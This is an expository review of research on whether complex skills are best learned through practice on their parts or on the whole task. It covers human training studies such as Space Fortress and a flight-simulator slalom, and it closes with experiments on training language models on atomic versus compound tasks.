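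It is less clear how general this skill is. Other researchers found that scores on two tasks performed at once predict success in flight training better than scores on single tasks, which suggests an ability that goes beyond one pair of tasks. In a later experiment, though, people who practised tracking and a perceptual task together for six sessions improved a great deal at that combination but showed no sign of improvement on tests of related abilities.

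### Schneider and Detweiler's model

Schneider and Detweiler built their explanation into a computer simulation called CAP1. It is a connectionist model, a network of simple units that learns by changing the strength of the connections between them. The units form modules that specialise in vision, speech, movement and so on. Modules exchange messages over a shared set of connections called the inner loop. Each message is a pattern of activity across the sending module's 200 output units.

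In Schneider and Detweiler's model, any number of modules can transmit at once, but a receiving module adds together everything that arrives, so two unrelated messages of equal strength garble each other. Attention is a controller that strengthens or weakens messages and lets the most urgent one through first.

Their main example is a search task in which a person remembers two categories, sees two words, and presses a button if either word belongs to either category. A beginner has to compare each word with each category. The model does this by adding the two patterns and measuring the length of the result. For two patterns of length 1 with correlation r, the length is:

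√(1 + 1 + 2r)

The network compares two patterns by adding them. The sum has a length of 2 if the patterns are identical and 1.41 if they are unrelated, so a long sum counts as a match. Four comparisons at 0.2 seconds each, plus 0.2 seconds to release the response, require one second of attention. With practice, the network forms direct links from words to responses and no longer needs the comparisons. Attention is then needed only to pass on each word and the response, for 0.1 seconds each. Eventually the target words trigger their own transmission.

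| Phase | Trials | Attention needed | Effect of a second task |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 1. Comparison with items held briefly in memory | 1–4 | 1.0 s | The learner loses the items and makes many errors |
| 2. The current context restores the items | 5–20 | 1.0 s | The learner recovers from an unrelated interruption, but not from a search for new categories |
| 3. The goal restores the items | 21–100 | 1.0 s | The learner can alternate, finishing one task before starting the other |
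| 4. The word evokes the response, with brief help from attention | 101–200 | 0.3 s | The tasks can overlap if they use different modules and leave short gaps |
| 5. Automatic processing | Over 200 | 0 s | The tasks can run together unless their messages collide |

As the last row shows, two automatic tasks can still interfere with each other. Neither needs attention any longer, but both still send messages over the inner loop, for about 0.1 seconds per display in this example. Someone who has practised the tasks only separately has never had to keep those messages apart.

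People who practise two tasks together make seven adjustments that bring little or no benefit to someone doing one task. They learn what they can drop, postpone or prepare in advance. Helicopter pilots, for instance, rehearse their possible actions aloud before they rise into an enemy's line of fire. Learners also abandon laborious methods, as readers do when they stop sounding out each word, and they choose methods for the two tasks that don't interfere with each other. People remembering the positions of digits while tracking a target did better when they stored the positions in words than when they pictured them.

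Learners also reduce traffic on the inner loop or spread it out by alternating between messages, shortening them, and combining several into one. Air traffic controllers who chat over the radio in quiet periods switch to clipped jargon when they get busy. A typist who treats "the" as one unit sends the fingers one message instead of three.

The remaining adjustment makes colliding messages harmless. Suppose that somebody presses button A for animal names and button B for other words, and says "target" on hearing a high tone. If this person once learned to press button D for the same tone, the tone still sends D to the hand just as the word sends A. Joint practice weakens the old link, until the tone evokes an even mixture of A and B and no longer sways the choice between them. Learners have to do this for every message separately. With ten visual signals that call for three hand movements,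 and five sounds that call for two spoken replies, the number of cross-links to retrain is:

(10 × 2) + (5 × 3) = 35

In 1975, Shaffer studied a skilled typist who could type from a printed page while repeating prose she heard, losing only about 10 per cent of her speed and accuracy. Her performance suffered badly when she had to type what she heard and read aloud what she saw. In the model's terms, long experience of copy typing had strengthened the links from eye to hand and weakened those that would have interfered.

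The simulation shows that a system built this way would behave much as people do, but not that people are built this way. Schneider and Detweiler already had the 1984 results when they wrote, so those results don't test the model independently, and the trial numbers in the table are impressions from laboratory search tasks. Trainers could, however, check one of the model's predictions. Six of the seven adjustments should develop under almost any heavy load, so someone who has practised task A with B should cope better when A is later combined with C. Only the seventh, retraining the cross-links, requires practice on the exact combination.

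### Habits from practice in isolation

Practising one task alone can also teach people habits they later have to unlearn. A learner driver who practises changing gear in a parked car can look down at the lever every time, which causes no trouble until the car is moving.

In Schneider and Detweiler's model, practising a task alone is likely to lengthen its messages. If the hand needs only 0.1 seconds of signal to start a movement, transmitting for 0.5 seconds makes the message more reliable and does no harm when nothing else is waiting. When a second task is added, the extra time delays that task's messages.

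Schneider saw something similar in people searching for letters. Some kept checking items one by one long after most of the others had switched to a faster parallel search. When the experimenters pressed them to respond more quickly, their reaction times often changed abruptly, as if the faster method had been available for some time but they had never needed it.

The best method for one part of a task can depend on the other parts performed with it. An air controller can use arithmetic or picture the flight paths to work out where two aircraft will meet. An instructor who teaches this part in isolation will teach whichever method is faster. But picturing the paths may interfere with navigation, and arithmetic may interfere with calculating flying times. A trainee could therefore excel at the part using a method that works badly in the whole task.

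### Combining information into one response

Steering and talking call for separate responses. In many jobs, though, a person has to combine two sources of information to make one response, which adds a step that using either source alone doesn't require. In 1991 Yee, Hunt and Pellegrino introduced information coordination tasks to study this step.

Law, Morrin and Pellegrino (1993), in *Complex Information Coordination Performance*, showed people two moving ships and a sentence such as "The white ship will not arrive after the black ship." People had to judge which ship would arrive first, interpret the sentence, and decide whether it was true. Researchers can also test the arrival judgement and the sentence separately. If people differed only in those two components, their component scores would predict their scores on the combined task, apart from random error. The component scores leave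 some reliable variation unexplained, which Law and colleagues attribute to a separate ability to coordinate information. Morrin, Law and Pellegrino (1994) found further evidence for such abilities, but they contributed less to performance as people gained experience.

In coordination tasks, making one component harder, such as by using a more complicated sentence, usually does less damage when the person also has to watch the ships than when they do that component alone. Simple competition for attention does not fit this result well, because if it were the whole explanation, the added difficulty should do more damage when the tasks are combined.

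Law and colleagues then compared two ways of training. Thirty-five people practised arrival judgements alone, and 33 practised the combined task with feedback on the arrival judgement. After three training sessions, both groups had improved by the same amount, but they differed in how much their performance depended on working memory, the capacity to hold and manipulate information for a short time. So two groups with the same average can be doing a task in different ways.

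This is fairly good evidence for part practice, but every participant had attempted the combined task before training. With groups of this size, the experiment had less than an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference smaller than about 0.7 standard deviations.

### Better performance without better parts

Salthouse and Prill (1983), in *Analysis of a Perceptual Skill*, asked what distinguishes people who are good at a simple video game. A target crosses the screen from left to right at varying speeds and angles, and the player has to time a shot straight up to hit it. They assumed that a player lines up the point above the launcher, estimates when and at what height the target will pass over the launcher, estimates the projectile's flight time, and then decides whether to fire.

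In three experiments with 32 students each, the top quarter of players hit the target on 34 to 38 per cent of trials and the bottom quarter on about 20 per cent. The two groups were much closer on separate tests of the components. Seven of the component measures were sensitive enough to reflect the test's difficulty, and the groups differed on only three of those. On two of the three, they differed only on the easiest items.

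When the target took longer to reach the launcher, the good players hit it more often, while the poor players gained little or nothing. Salthouse and Prill inferred that good players keep revising their estimates, whereas poor players estimate once and wait. To test this, they hid the target after the first 217 milliseconds, so players had no new information to use in revising their estimates. The good players' hit rate dropped to 16 per cent and the poor players' to 10 per cent, and the good players no longer benefited from extra time.

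In a fourth experiment, eight people practised the whole game for 1,800 trials between two tests. Their hit rate rose from 26 to 37 per cent, yet they were no more accurate on the components than unpractised players who had started at the same level. Strategy is a less certain explanation here, because practice increased the benefit of extra time only slightly, and the increase was not statistically significant. The groups were small, and the component tests measured accuracy but not speed. Salthouse and Prill also found no way to test the decision to fire, which may be the most important component. Even so, the players improved a good deal at the whole game with no measurable improvement in the parts, which casts some doubt on whether drilling those parts would produce the same skill.

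### When should learners meet the whole task?

Schneider and Detweiler advise practising each component separately until it reaches the fourth phase, which takes around a hundred trials in their search tasks, and then moving to combinations. In the first three phases, a beginner has no attention to spare, and the adjustments for doing two tasks together depend on the components being stable. Once a component reaches the fourth phase, more practice on it alone brings less and less benefit for the time spent.

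John Anderson's theory of skill acquisition offers a rival view. Learners begin with facts and instructions, solve problems slowly by general methods, and in doing so compile specific rules for action. Goettl and Shute explain that the whole task is therefore most useful early on, when it provides a template for the rules being formed. Someone who compiles rules on isolated parts may end up with rules that don't fit the whole task. In the repair to the online shop's order page, such a rule might be "change this line and stop".

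Some evidence supports mastering the parts first. According to Goettl and Shute, Carlson, Khoo and Elliot (1990) concluded that trainees should get enough practice on the components before they meet the target task. Fisk, Rogers and colleagues (1991) also had success with part practice in *Automatic Information Processing and High-Performance Skills*. They trained people to search for members of six categories, either all together or in sets of two or three. Practice in sets was best for learning to spot the targets, and people could combine the sets into one. They retained what they had combined after a month without practice. But the categories didn't depend on one another, and Naylor and Briggs would have recommended part practice for that sort of task anyway.

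In the experiment by Rieck and colleagues, beginners gained most from doing two tasks together from the start. Johnson and Haygood found a similar result in 1984 with simulated driving and a visual detection task. Trainees who did both tasks while the driving became progressively harder later performed better than those who had practised single tasks. Beginners in both experiments could manage the two tasks together, so they may never have experienced the overload that worried Schneider and Detweiler.

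Both positions give reasons to avoid long practice on isolated parts, and they disagree mainly about the first hours of training. Deciding between them would require experiments that keep the total amount of practice constant and vary only when the whole task is introduced, and few of these experiments did that. In 1987, Schneider and Detweiler called for studies of how trainers should divide a fixed amount of time, and expected that pooling experiments with different amounts of practice would settle nothing. Goettl and Shute left the question open and gave all their trainees a brief attempt at the complete flight task before training began. That attempt might have been enough to provide a template, but because every trainee had it, the results can't show whether it helped.

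## Which kinds of part practice carry over to the whole?

Training methods are hard to compare when every experimenter uses a different task. Between 1983 and 1986, several laboratories avoided this problem by testing their methods on the same video game, Space Fortress, with funding from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. Mane and Donchin (1989) explain in *The Space Fortress Game* that they wanted a game that was representative of complex real-life tasks and would still challenge people after long practice.

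The player steers a ship around a fortress in frictionless space, where the ship keeps drifting until the player turns it and applies thrust. The fortress swivels to follow the ship and fires at it. Moon, Bothell and Anderson set out the rules in *Using a Cognitive Model to Provide Instruction for a Dynamic Task* (2011). To destroy the fortress, the player must hit it ten times, with shots at least a quarter of a second apart, and then fire two shots less than a quarter of a second apart. Meanwhile, mines appear and chase the ship. A letter marks each mine as friend or enemy, and the two kinds need different responses, so the player has to remember three letters shown before the game. Symbols also flash beneath the fortress, and two dollar signs in a row let the player claim a bonus.

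The parts of Space Fortress happen together and affect one another. For instance, aiming is easier when the ship stays close to the fortress. The game produced some of the best results for part practice, even though experiments on other tasks suggest that people should learn it best by playing all of it.

### What people learn by just playing

One reason may be that plain practice on the whole game is fairly easy to beat. In *Unsupervised Practice*, Foss, Fabiani and colleagues (1989) gave 40 male students the rules but no coaching and had them play for ten one-hour sessions. Their scores rose steadily and were still rising at the end, but the students had settled into different ways of flying. Eleven circled the fortress slowly, and their best scores in the last session averaged 4,161. Fifteen circled rapidly and averaged 3,232. Eight mostly flew in straight lines, although the instructions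 had suggested avoiding this, and averaged 3,031. The other six fitted none of these patterns.

Many of the slow circlers had also done well on an aiming test before training, so their flying style may not explain all of their advantage. But players did not all arrive at the same method after ten hours with the whole game. Designers of part practice usually work out a good strategy first and then choose parts that teach it. When their programme beats plain practice of the whole task, the strategy may explain the gain as much as the division into parts does.

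The aiming test also shows how far skill at one part can predict skill at the whole. The ship could only rotate, and the student had to shoot a stationary mine that appeared somewhere new every second. Scores on this test correlated 0.67 with hits on the fortress in the tenth session, but only 0.44 with the total game score. Aiming therefore accounts for about 45 per cent of the variation in hits and 20 per cent of the variation in total score (the squares of the correlations). Both correlations might have been higher if Foss and colleagues had not excluded people with very low aiming scores.

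### Separate parts or a shifting emphasis

Mane, Adams and Donchin (1989), in *Adaptive and Part-Whole Training in the Acquisition of a Complex Perceptual-Motor Skill*, had one group practise essential subtasks before playing the whole game. Two other groups had adaptive training, in which the time pressure rose or fell to suit the player's performance. Part practice gave better results than any other method. Only one of the adaptive groups did better than the control group.

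Adaptive training simplifies a task while keeping all its parts together, but it can still teach the wrong timing. Mane and colleagues found that practice on the slow game interfered with performance on the fast one. A player who gets used to slow mines may learn to wait before shooting, which hurts performance when mines move faster.

Frederiksen and White, also in 1989, analysed the skills and knowledge that the game requires and trained people on those components, a method they called principled task decomposition. They treated the skills as a hierarchy, in which destroying the fortress depends on keeping the ship in a good orbit. Goettl and Shute count this work among the successes of fractionation. It may have succeeded because the analysis identified how the parts depend on one another before training separated them.

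In the same year, Gopher, Weil and Siegel took a different approach, called variable-priority training. Their players always played the whole game but gave priority to controlling the ship, handling the mines or managing the bonuses at different times. According to Goettl and Shute, Gopher and his colleagues thought of a complex task as a set of responses that higher-level strategies organise and coordinate. Shifting the emphasis lets a beginner concentrate on one component while staying aware of the others. A player who is concentrating on the ship still sees mines arrive, and learns how far they can safely reduce their attention to the mines. This was the method that did so well in the pooled results from many experiments.

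Fabiani, Buckley and colleagues (1989), in *The Training of Complex Task Performance*, compared the two approaches directly. They divided 33 people among three training programmes. The hierarchical group spent part of its time on subtasks meant to build the elements of the best strategy. The integrated group always played the whole game, with instructions and feedback that emphasised particular components. A control group simply played the game.

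The hierarchical group reached the highest scores on the game alone, followed by the integrated group and then the control group. But when Fabiani and colleagues later gave the players other tasks to do during the game, the tasks interfered least with the integrated group's performance.

A trainer who tested only the game would choose the hierarchical method. If the job involved frequent interruptions, the trainer would have reason to prefer the integrated one. But a player whose score drops from 5,000 to 4,000 under interruption still outscores one who drops from 4,000 to 3,800, despite losing more. Before choosing a test of whole-task competence, the trainer has to decide which conditions the skill must cope with, and whether the final score or the size of the drop matters more.

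The total score can also hide what people have learned. In a three-month programme, 35 healthy older adults played Space Fortress with either standard instructions or a shifting emphasis. The players with standard instructions had higher total scores, mainly because they collected more bonus points, but those with the shifting emphasis did better at destroying the fortress, the main aim of the game.

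Lee, Boot and colleagues (2012), in *Performance gains from directed training do not transfer to untrained tasks*, trained people on the game Space Fortress for 30 hours. One group followed a hybrid programme that combined work on specific skills with shifting priorities, while the other tried to get the highest score. The hybrid group became better at the game, especially people who had started badly, and kept its advantage seven months later. Because the programme combined two methods, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Neither group did better on untrained tasks than people who had played the game only a little. However, Moon and colleagues cite a 1994 experiment by Gopher, Weil and Bareket as evidence that skill from Space Fortress can transfer to flying, so the evidence on wider benefits is mixed.

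Part practice has had less success with Tetris, a game in which the player fits falling blocks together. *The Jig-saw of Part-task Training in Dynamic Task Environments* reports an experiment in which 78 young adults either practised an important element of the game, with or without feedback, or played the whole game. Their gains suggested that whole-task training may work best when the parts are highly interdependent.

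### Finding the parts that matter

Goettl and Shute tested whether trainers could find the useful parts by experiment. Their task was a slalom on a desktop flight simulator, in which people flew through as many gates as they could in three minutes. On the easy courses, they could usually see the next gate from the one they were passing through. The difficult courses had sharper turns and steeper climbs and dives, and the next gate was rarely in view.

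They divided the slalom into 19 component tasks. Some were elementary, such as returning a tilted plane to level flight or rolling it to a set angle. Others involved reaching a new heading and altitude, flying through a single gate, or finding a gate on a radar map and then flying through it. The simulator favored part practice in one respect, because its three axes of rotation were independent. Rolling the plane did not affect its altitude, whereas banking a real aircraft does.

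Goettl and Shute recruited 80 adults with no experience of the simulator and gave them all a short attempt at the slalom. One group then spent the first day practicing the slalom, and the other practiced the 19 components. On the second day everyone flew the slalom. On easy courses, the group trained on the components passed through an average of 12.83 gates and the group trained on the slalom 16.41, a transfer ratio of 0.78.

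The first block of tests on the second day shows how much the part-trained group had gained. The whole-trained group had averaged 4.71 gates early in training and now averaged 14.07, while the part-trained group averaged 10.13. Part practice had therefore produced this share of the gain from whole practice:

(10.13 − 4.71) ÷ (14.07 − 4.71) ≈ 0.58

The figure for difficult courses was about 55 per cent. So the part-trained group had learned a good deal that was useful in the slalom, but less efficiently.

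Part practice was worse than whole practice mainly for people with low spatial aptitude, as measured by tests of memory, speed and reasoning with shapes. On difficult courses, low-aptitude people made 49.9 per cent of the gates after whole practice and 36.9 per cent after part practice. High-aptitude people made 52.9 per cent after whole practice and 59.3 per cent after part practice, but that difference was not statistically significant.

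Goettl and Shute had predicted the opposite, because part practice is meant to make learning easier for people who struggle with the whole task. They argued that much of the part practice was irrelevant to the slalom and that only high-aptitude people could make up for the wasted time. Struggling learners may need smaller tasks, but practicing irrelevant ones can leave them further behind.

To find out which components were relevant, they used backward transfer, which reverses the usual experiment. People practise the whole task and then take tests on the parts. If they do better on a part than people who have been practising that part directly, practice on the whole has probably exercised the skill it requires. Goettl and Shute combined the 19 tasks into five groups and expressed the difference as a share of the improvement still possible. For flying through a single gate, the part-trained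 group had averaged 68.57 per cent during its training, and the whole-trained group later scored 88.41 per cent:

(88.41 − 68.57) ÷ (100 − 68.57) ≈ 0.63

| Component | Part-trained group, during training | Whole-trained group, after training | Backward transfer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flying through a single gate | 68.6% | 88.4% | 63% |
| Rolling to a set angle | 41.7% | 61.9% | 35% |
| Finding a gate on the radar map | 35.1% | 40.8% | 9% |
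| Recovering level flight | 83.9% | 83.1% | −5% |
| Reaching a set heading and altitude | 77.3% | 76.1% | −5% |

Only the first two components showed substantial transfer. The negative figures were small and not statistically significant, so they are weak evidence that practising those components did harm. But they suggest that slalom pilots had little use for some skills that had looked essential when Goettl and Shute analysed the task.

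Backward transfer can miss a component that matters but doesn't improve with practice. People with high spatial aptitude did better at both the slalom and the radar-map tasks, yet practising the slalom hardly improved anyone's performance with the map. Goettl and Shute point out that map-reading might be unimportant in the slalom, or might be an ability that a few days of practice can't change. The method also needs people who have become good at the whole task, and an overseer would have trouble finding them if nobody can judge the work as a whole.

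Goettl and Shute tested the selection in a second experiment with another 132 people, of whom 119 finished. One group practised the slalom, a second practised mainly single gates, and a third practised headings, altitudes and some map-reading. Each group trained for three hours and took two hours of slalom tests the next day.

In the first half-hour, the whole-trained group was more accurate on easy courses than the two part-trained groups. By the second half-hour, the gate group had caught up and was significantly more accurate than the group that had practised headings and altitudes. By the last half-hour, the groups no longer differed significantly. The number of gates people flew through showed a similar pattern, but the differences between groups were never significant.

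Practice on the right parts therefore matched whole practice, but only after some time on the whole task. The group that had practised single gates achieved 79 per cent of the whole-trained group's gain in gates flown in the first half-hour, and 112 per cent in the second. Practising single gates seems to have prepared people to learn the slalom quickly. An overseer who deployed a learner straight after part practice would have seen the lower first result.

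The successful parts were also the most like the slalom. To fly through one gate, a person has to judge the angle, roll, pitch and aim together, and the slalom consists of doing this repeatedly. Goettl and Shute classed these parts as segmentation and the other components as fractionation. Their experiment can't separate the benefit of choosing parts by backward transfer from the benefit of choosing short pieces of the real task. To separate the two, they suggested comparing segments with fractionated components that had shown equal backward transfer.

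Other successes that Goettl and Shute describe also used short pieces of the real task. In 1990 Ash and Holding taught a keyboard sequence in three segments of eight notes, which worked better than practising the whole sequence. In 1980 Bailey, Hughes and Jones taught the air-to-ground attack by backward chaining. Trainees mastered the final approach, then practised it together with the roll-in, and kept adding earlier segments, so every attempt ran to the real end of the task, as in Wightman's carrier landings. They did better than trainees who practised the whole attack from the start.

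Goettl and Shute concluded that any task could benefit from part practice, provided that the trainer validates the division into parts, puts the parts in a suitable order, accounts for differences between learners, and brings the parts back together effectively. The last condition rules out leaving learners to join the parts by themselves.

### The decomposition thesis

The strongest case for decomposition comes from studies of how learning happens. In *Spanning seven orders of magnitude*, Anderson (2002) defends the decomposition thesis that the learning in a course of about a hundred hours consists of many brief events, each involving a small unit of knowledge. The rival view is that learning depends on abrupt reorganisations, such as a moment of insight or a switch to a new strategy.

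Much of Anderson's evidence comes from computer tutors for mathematics and programming. The designers describe what a student has to learn in a course as a set of "if–then" rules, typically about 500, each covering about ten seconds of work. The tutors can use a student's progress on individual rules to predict performance on some complex problems, such as writing a function in the programming language Lisp.

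*Does learning a complex task have to be complex?* (Lee and Anderson, 2001) applied the same idea to a simplified air traffic control game. Taatgen and Lee explain in *Production Compilation* that players take planes from a queue, move them between holding levels and land them before they run out of fuel. The wind, the state of the ground and the type of plane determine which runways are suitable. Players gain 50 points for each landing, lose 10 for breaking a rule and lose 100 for letting a plane run out of fuel. A new plane joins the queue about every seven seconds, so players have to keep several in mind.

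Lee and Anderson divided this activity into short units, such as landing one plane, and divided those into smaller actions. Anderson reports that players became experts by improving at the individual components. If so, learning a complex whole can be broken down into learning very small pieces, even in a task that changes while people are doing it.

Some components also help when people practise them in isolation. Anderson describes experiments by Haverty in 1999, in which students practised either the 17-times or the 19-times table and then looked for patterns in sequences. The sequence 38, 57, 76, for example, consists of multiples of 19. In one experiment, students solved 37 per cent of the problems that used the table they had practised and 21 per cent of those that used the other table. In another, the figures were 35 and 25 per cent. These results directly support the component fluency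 hypothesis. But the experiments compared practice on one table with practice on the other, not with practice at finding patterns, and students still failed most of the problems.

### Why isolated practice doesn't follow from the thesis

The air traffic players improved at the components while playing the complete game. Lee and Anderson's analysis shows where they improved, but not whether they would have improved as much, or in the same way, by practising the components separately. To test that, an experimenter would have to compare the two kinds of practice, as Goettl and Shute did with the slalom.

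What people learn from part practice gives reason to expect some kinds to carry over better than others. In Taatgen and Lee's account, a rule has a condition as well as an action. Suppose a player lands a DC-10, a type of plane, on the short runway. The player may form the rule "if the plane is a DC-10, use the short runway", but the game allows this only in some weather and runway conditions. A player who practises landings only in good weather can perform this part perfectly and still have a rule that fails in the complete game.

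Taatgen and Lee also describe how small rules combine. They built a computer model of the air traffic task that starts with written instructions and some general rules for following them. To land a plane, the model first retrieves the instruction to look at the lowest holding level and the location of that level on the screen, then moves its gaze there. When these rules operate one after another, the model merges them into a single rule that goes straight from "land a plane" to looking at the bottom left of the screen. The new rule is faster because the model no longer has to retrieve the instructions.

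In this model, rules merge only when they operate in sequence. If a learner practises choosing a plane on one day and choosing a runway on another, the last step of the first part never leads into the first step of the second. The learner can form efficient rules within each part but has no chance to form one that links them. The missing rule is itself a small unit of knowledge, so its absence is consistent with the decomposition thesis. A list of 500 rules for a whole course can include these linking rules even if exercises on the separate parts leave them out.

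Anderson also describes a model of expert performance on the air traffic task in which looking, deciding, preparing a movement and pressing a key overlap. Much of the expert's speed comes from this overlap. A researcher can time each action separately, but practice on single actions leaves out this form of time-sharing.

Anderson separates the decomposition thesis from a relevance thesis, which says that attention to small units can improve teaching. The computer tutors provide good evidence for the relevance thesis. Students learn faster when they get feedback at each small step than when the same feedback covers a larger stretch of work. They also learn more when the tutor chooses problems that exercise the rules they find difficult. In a later experiment, a tutor tracked students' eye movements and advised them to use the formula if they made an error without looking at it. With this and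 similar prompts, students reached the same level of mastery 20 per cent faster.

In these lessons the students solved complete problems while the tutor followed their steps, which is closer to part-by-part grading than to isolated-part training. The tutor also covers the subject well enough to recognise nearly all the steps a student might take. According to Anderson, a mature tutor fails to recognise about 1 per cent of steps, and about a fifth of those are correct. Dividing problems into steps also works partly because the steps in these subjects are nearly independent. A student rewriting an equation can often ignore the rest of the problem for a moment, but a programmer repairing a shared function can't safely ignore the rest of the program.

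### Teaching one part within the whole

Moon and colleagues separately tested a simpler schedule and better instruction, which part practice often combines. They had 81 people play Space Fortress for four one-hour sessions. Half had graded training in the first two sessions. Their games always involved flying and attacking the fortress, but gradually introduced the mines and bonuses and increased the speed. Independently of this, half the players received written advice on flying after their fifth game.

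The advice, which came from a computer model that played the game well, was to keep the ship close to the fortress and pointed straight at it, and to tap the keys instead of holding them down. Players were also to thrust briefly when the angle between the ship's aim and its direction of drift just exceeded 90 degrees, which bends the ship's path back into a circle around the fortress.

Graded training had no detectable effect on the scores, but about a page of advice, which players read once, still made a difference in the fourth session. Players who received it destroyed 23 per cent more fortresses. They stayed closer to the fortress and aimed at it more accurately, but were no better at the parts of the game that the advice did not cover.

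The advice had a significant effect on the total score only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would have given a p-value of about 0.09. The effects on flying and on attacking the fortress were clearer. Differences in ability between players had a much larger effect than the advice, and four sessions of practice had a larger effect still.

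The lack of an effect from graded training is also not decisive. Moon and colleagues had everyone play the full game at regular intervals to compare the groups, so only 24 of the 68 games in the graded programme differed from it. The experiment tested a gentler introduction to the full game and did not test isolated parts. Still, the result fits the suspicion that part practice in the earlier Space Fortress experiments worked partly by teaching a good strategy, because players here received the strategy directly and applied it in the full game.

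The best strategy also depended on the equipment. Moon and colleagues note that the expert way of flying in their version differed from the one Frederiksen and White identified in 1989, perhaps because players now used a keyboard instead of a joystick. The game still had the fortress, the mines and the bonuses, so a list of its parts would have looked much the same. But exercises designed around the old way of flying could have made people skilled at a method that was no longer the best one.

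## Do language models trained on separate skills learn to combine them?

Almost everyone in the experiments on part practice eventually attempted the whole task, if only during the test. Researchers can leave the whole task out of the training they give a language model, and the model doesn't learn from taking a test. Experiments on language models therefore come much closer to training on the parts alone.

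Most of these experiments start with a model already trained on a large body of text and train it further in one of two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, researchers show the model worked examples and adjust it to make those answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, and researchers reward the successful ones to make similar attempts more likely. The models are small by current standards, with between half a billion and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how a model behaves.

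### One operation or many

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compared training on parts with training on wholes, much as Naylor and Briggs had done with people. Their tasks involve data structures, which are standard ways for a program to store information. The simplest is an array, an ordered list whose positions count from 0. An atomic task consists of one operation, such as inserting 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A compound task consists of several in a row. If the model must also delete the number at position 0 and then insert 5 at position 1, the answer is [2, 5, 4, 3]. Each position refers to the current list, so a model that loses track of one change will put later numbers in the wrong place.

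The main experiments used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model. One copy was trained with reinforcement learning on atomic tasks only, and another was trained for the same number of steps on compound tasks only. Both were trained on problems of length 5 to 10 and tested on lengths up to 30.

In the easiest compound tasks, the model repeats a single skill, such as insertion. Atomic training made the model better at single insertions but only marginally better at long chains of them, while compound training improved both. Other tasks mixed insertions and deletions at random. Atomic training helped little or not at all on these, and the model did worse the more often a problem switched between operations, as did the model with no extra training. The compound-trained model was clearly better at the mixed tasks and about as good as the atomic-trained model at single operations. OLMo-3-7B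 and Llama-3.1-8B, from two other model families, showed the same pattern.

In the hardest tasks, the work divides into branches that later merge. The model had to build a segment tree, which summarises a list of numbers by halving it until only single numbers remain and then merging the summaries of the halves. Each summary includes the largest sum of any unbroken run of numbers. Suppose the list is −2, 3, 4, −1. The best run in the left half is 3 and the best in the right half is 4, but the best run in the whole list crosses the middle:

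3 + 4 = 7

To find it after working on each half separately, the model needs to identify the run in the left half that ends at the join and the run in the right half that starts there. Every model got nearly all the atomic tasks right, even without extra training. On the complete tree, the atomic-trained model was barely more accurate than the untrained one, and its accuracy fell quickly to near zero as the lists grew. The compound-trained model did much better, although its accuracy also dropped sharply on longer lists.

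Both kinds of training took the same number of steps, but compound training included more practice. A compound problem with eight operations requires eight insertions or deletions, while an atomic problem requires only one. This extra practice may explain some of the advantage of compound training on the chains. It can't explain the result for the segment tree, where the models had almost nothing left to learn about the parts.

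Skill at the whole transferred to the parts more easily than the reverse, as it did for the pilots who practised the slalom and then did well at single gates. He and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to errors that build up over many steps and to situations that atomic exercises rarely cover.

A pilot study made the comparison on a more practical task, in which a model answers a request by calling software functions. For example, it might call a weather service once for each city the user mentions. The atomic training set contained 300 requests that needed one call. The compound set contained 150 requests that needed several calls to the same function and 150 that needed several different functions. On a test with 100 requests of each kind, the atomic-trained model did not generalise well to multiple calls, while the compound-trained model did well on everything. However, these calls often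 don't depend on one another, so there may have been little to combine. A model rewarded for making one call might simply have learned to stop after one.

### Learning the parts first

Practice on compound tasks doesn't give a model skills it lacks. He et al. trained a model to build binary search trees, which keep values in sorted order, and then tested it on a two-dimensional version that also requires splitting sets of points. The training improved the model's performance on the two-dimensional version only slightly, while training directly on that version helped much more.

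In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied skills that a model has to learn from scratch. They wrote biographies of invented people, linked by relations such as "spouse" and "business partner". The two atomic skills were recalling facts from the training data and using facts that appeared only in the prompt. A composite question required both. One question asks for the occupation of the business partner of an organisation's new chief editor. The prompt names the editor, and the model has to recall who the editor's partner is and what that partner does.

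Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B in several ways and tested it on three kinds of composite question. Some used a familiar sequence of relations but concerned new people. Others put familiar relations into a new sequence. The hardest used at least one relation that did not appear in any training question.

| Training | Familiar sequences | New sequences | New relations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
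| Fine-tuning on parts | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| Fine-tuning on parts, then reinforcement learning on parts | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| Fine-tuning on wholes | 90% | 76% | 18% |
| Fine-tuning on parts, then reinforcement learning on wholes | 73% | 61% | 51% |
| Fine-tuning on parts and wholes together | 80% | 63% | 43% |

After fine-tuning alone, the transfer ratio for familiar sequences is 35 ÷ 90, or about 0.39, which is far below the averages for people. For new relations it is 24 ÷ 18, or about 1.3, so training on the parts works better there. Both ratios compare unequal amounts of practice, with about 181,000 composite training questions and 91,000 atomic ones. Even so, the result depends heavily on the choice of test, because a model that has learned wholes by imitation can do very well on sequences it has seen and much worse on others.

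More reinforcement learning on the parts hardly changed the results. Reinforcement learning on 12,800 composite questions roughly doubled the scores, and even 50 composite examples noticeably improved them. The model had to have both atomic skills first. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned a model on only one of them, the same reinforcement learning produced little generalisation.

They recommend training on the parts first and then rewarding practice on wholes. The advantage of this order is clearest for new relations. Across three runs, models trained this way averaged 49 per cent on those questions, against 32 per cent for models that had fine-tuning on wholes followed by reinforcement learning on wholes. The two groups did about equally well on familiar relations. With Llama-3.2-1B, starting with the parts gave better results on new relations (37 per cent against 17) but worse results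 on familiar sequences (75 against 84) and new sequences (59 against 72).

He and colleagues recommend training on compound tasks, and Cheng and colleagues recommend starting with atomic skills, but their results are compatible. In both experiments, models trained only on the parts did badly at the whole. The experiments differed in what the models could do beforehand. Qwen3-4B could already insert a number into a list, so compound training could build on that skill, while Cheng and colleagues' model first had to learn to recall facts about invented people. To perform well, both models needed competence at the parts, whether acquired before or during the experiment, and some practice at joining them. The last row of the table suggests that the parts need not come first, as long as training includes both the parts and practice at joining them.

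### Every component but not the sequence

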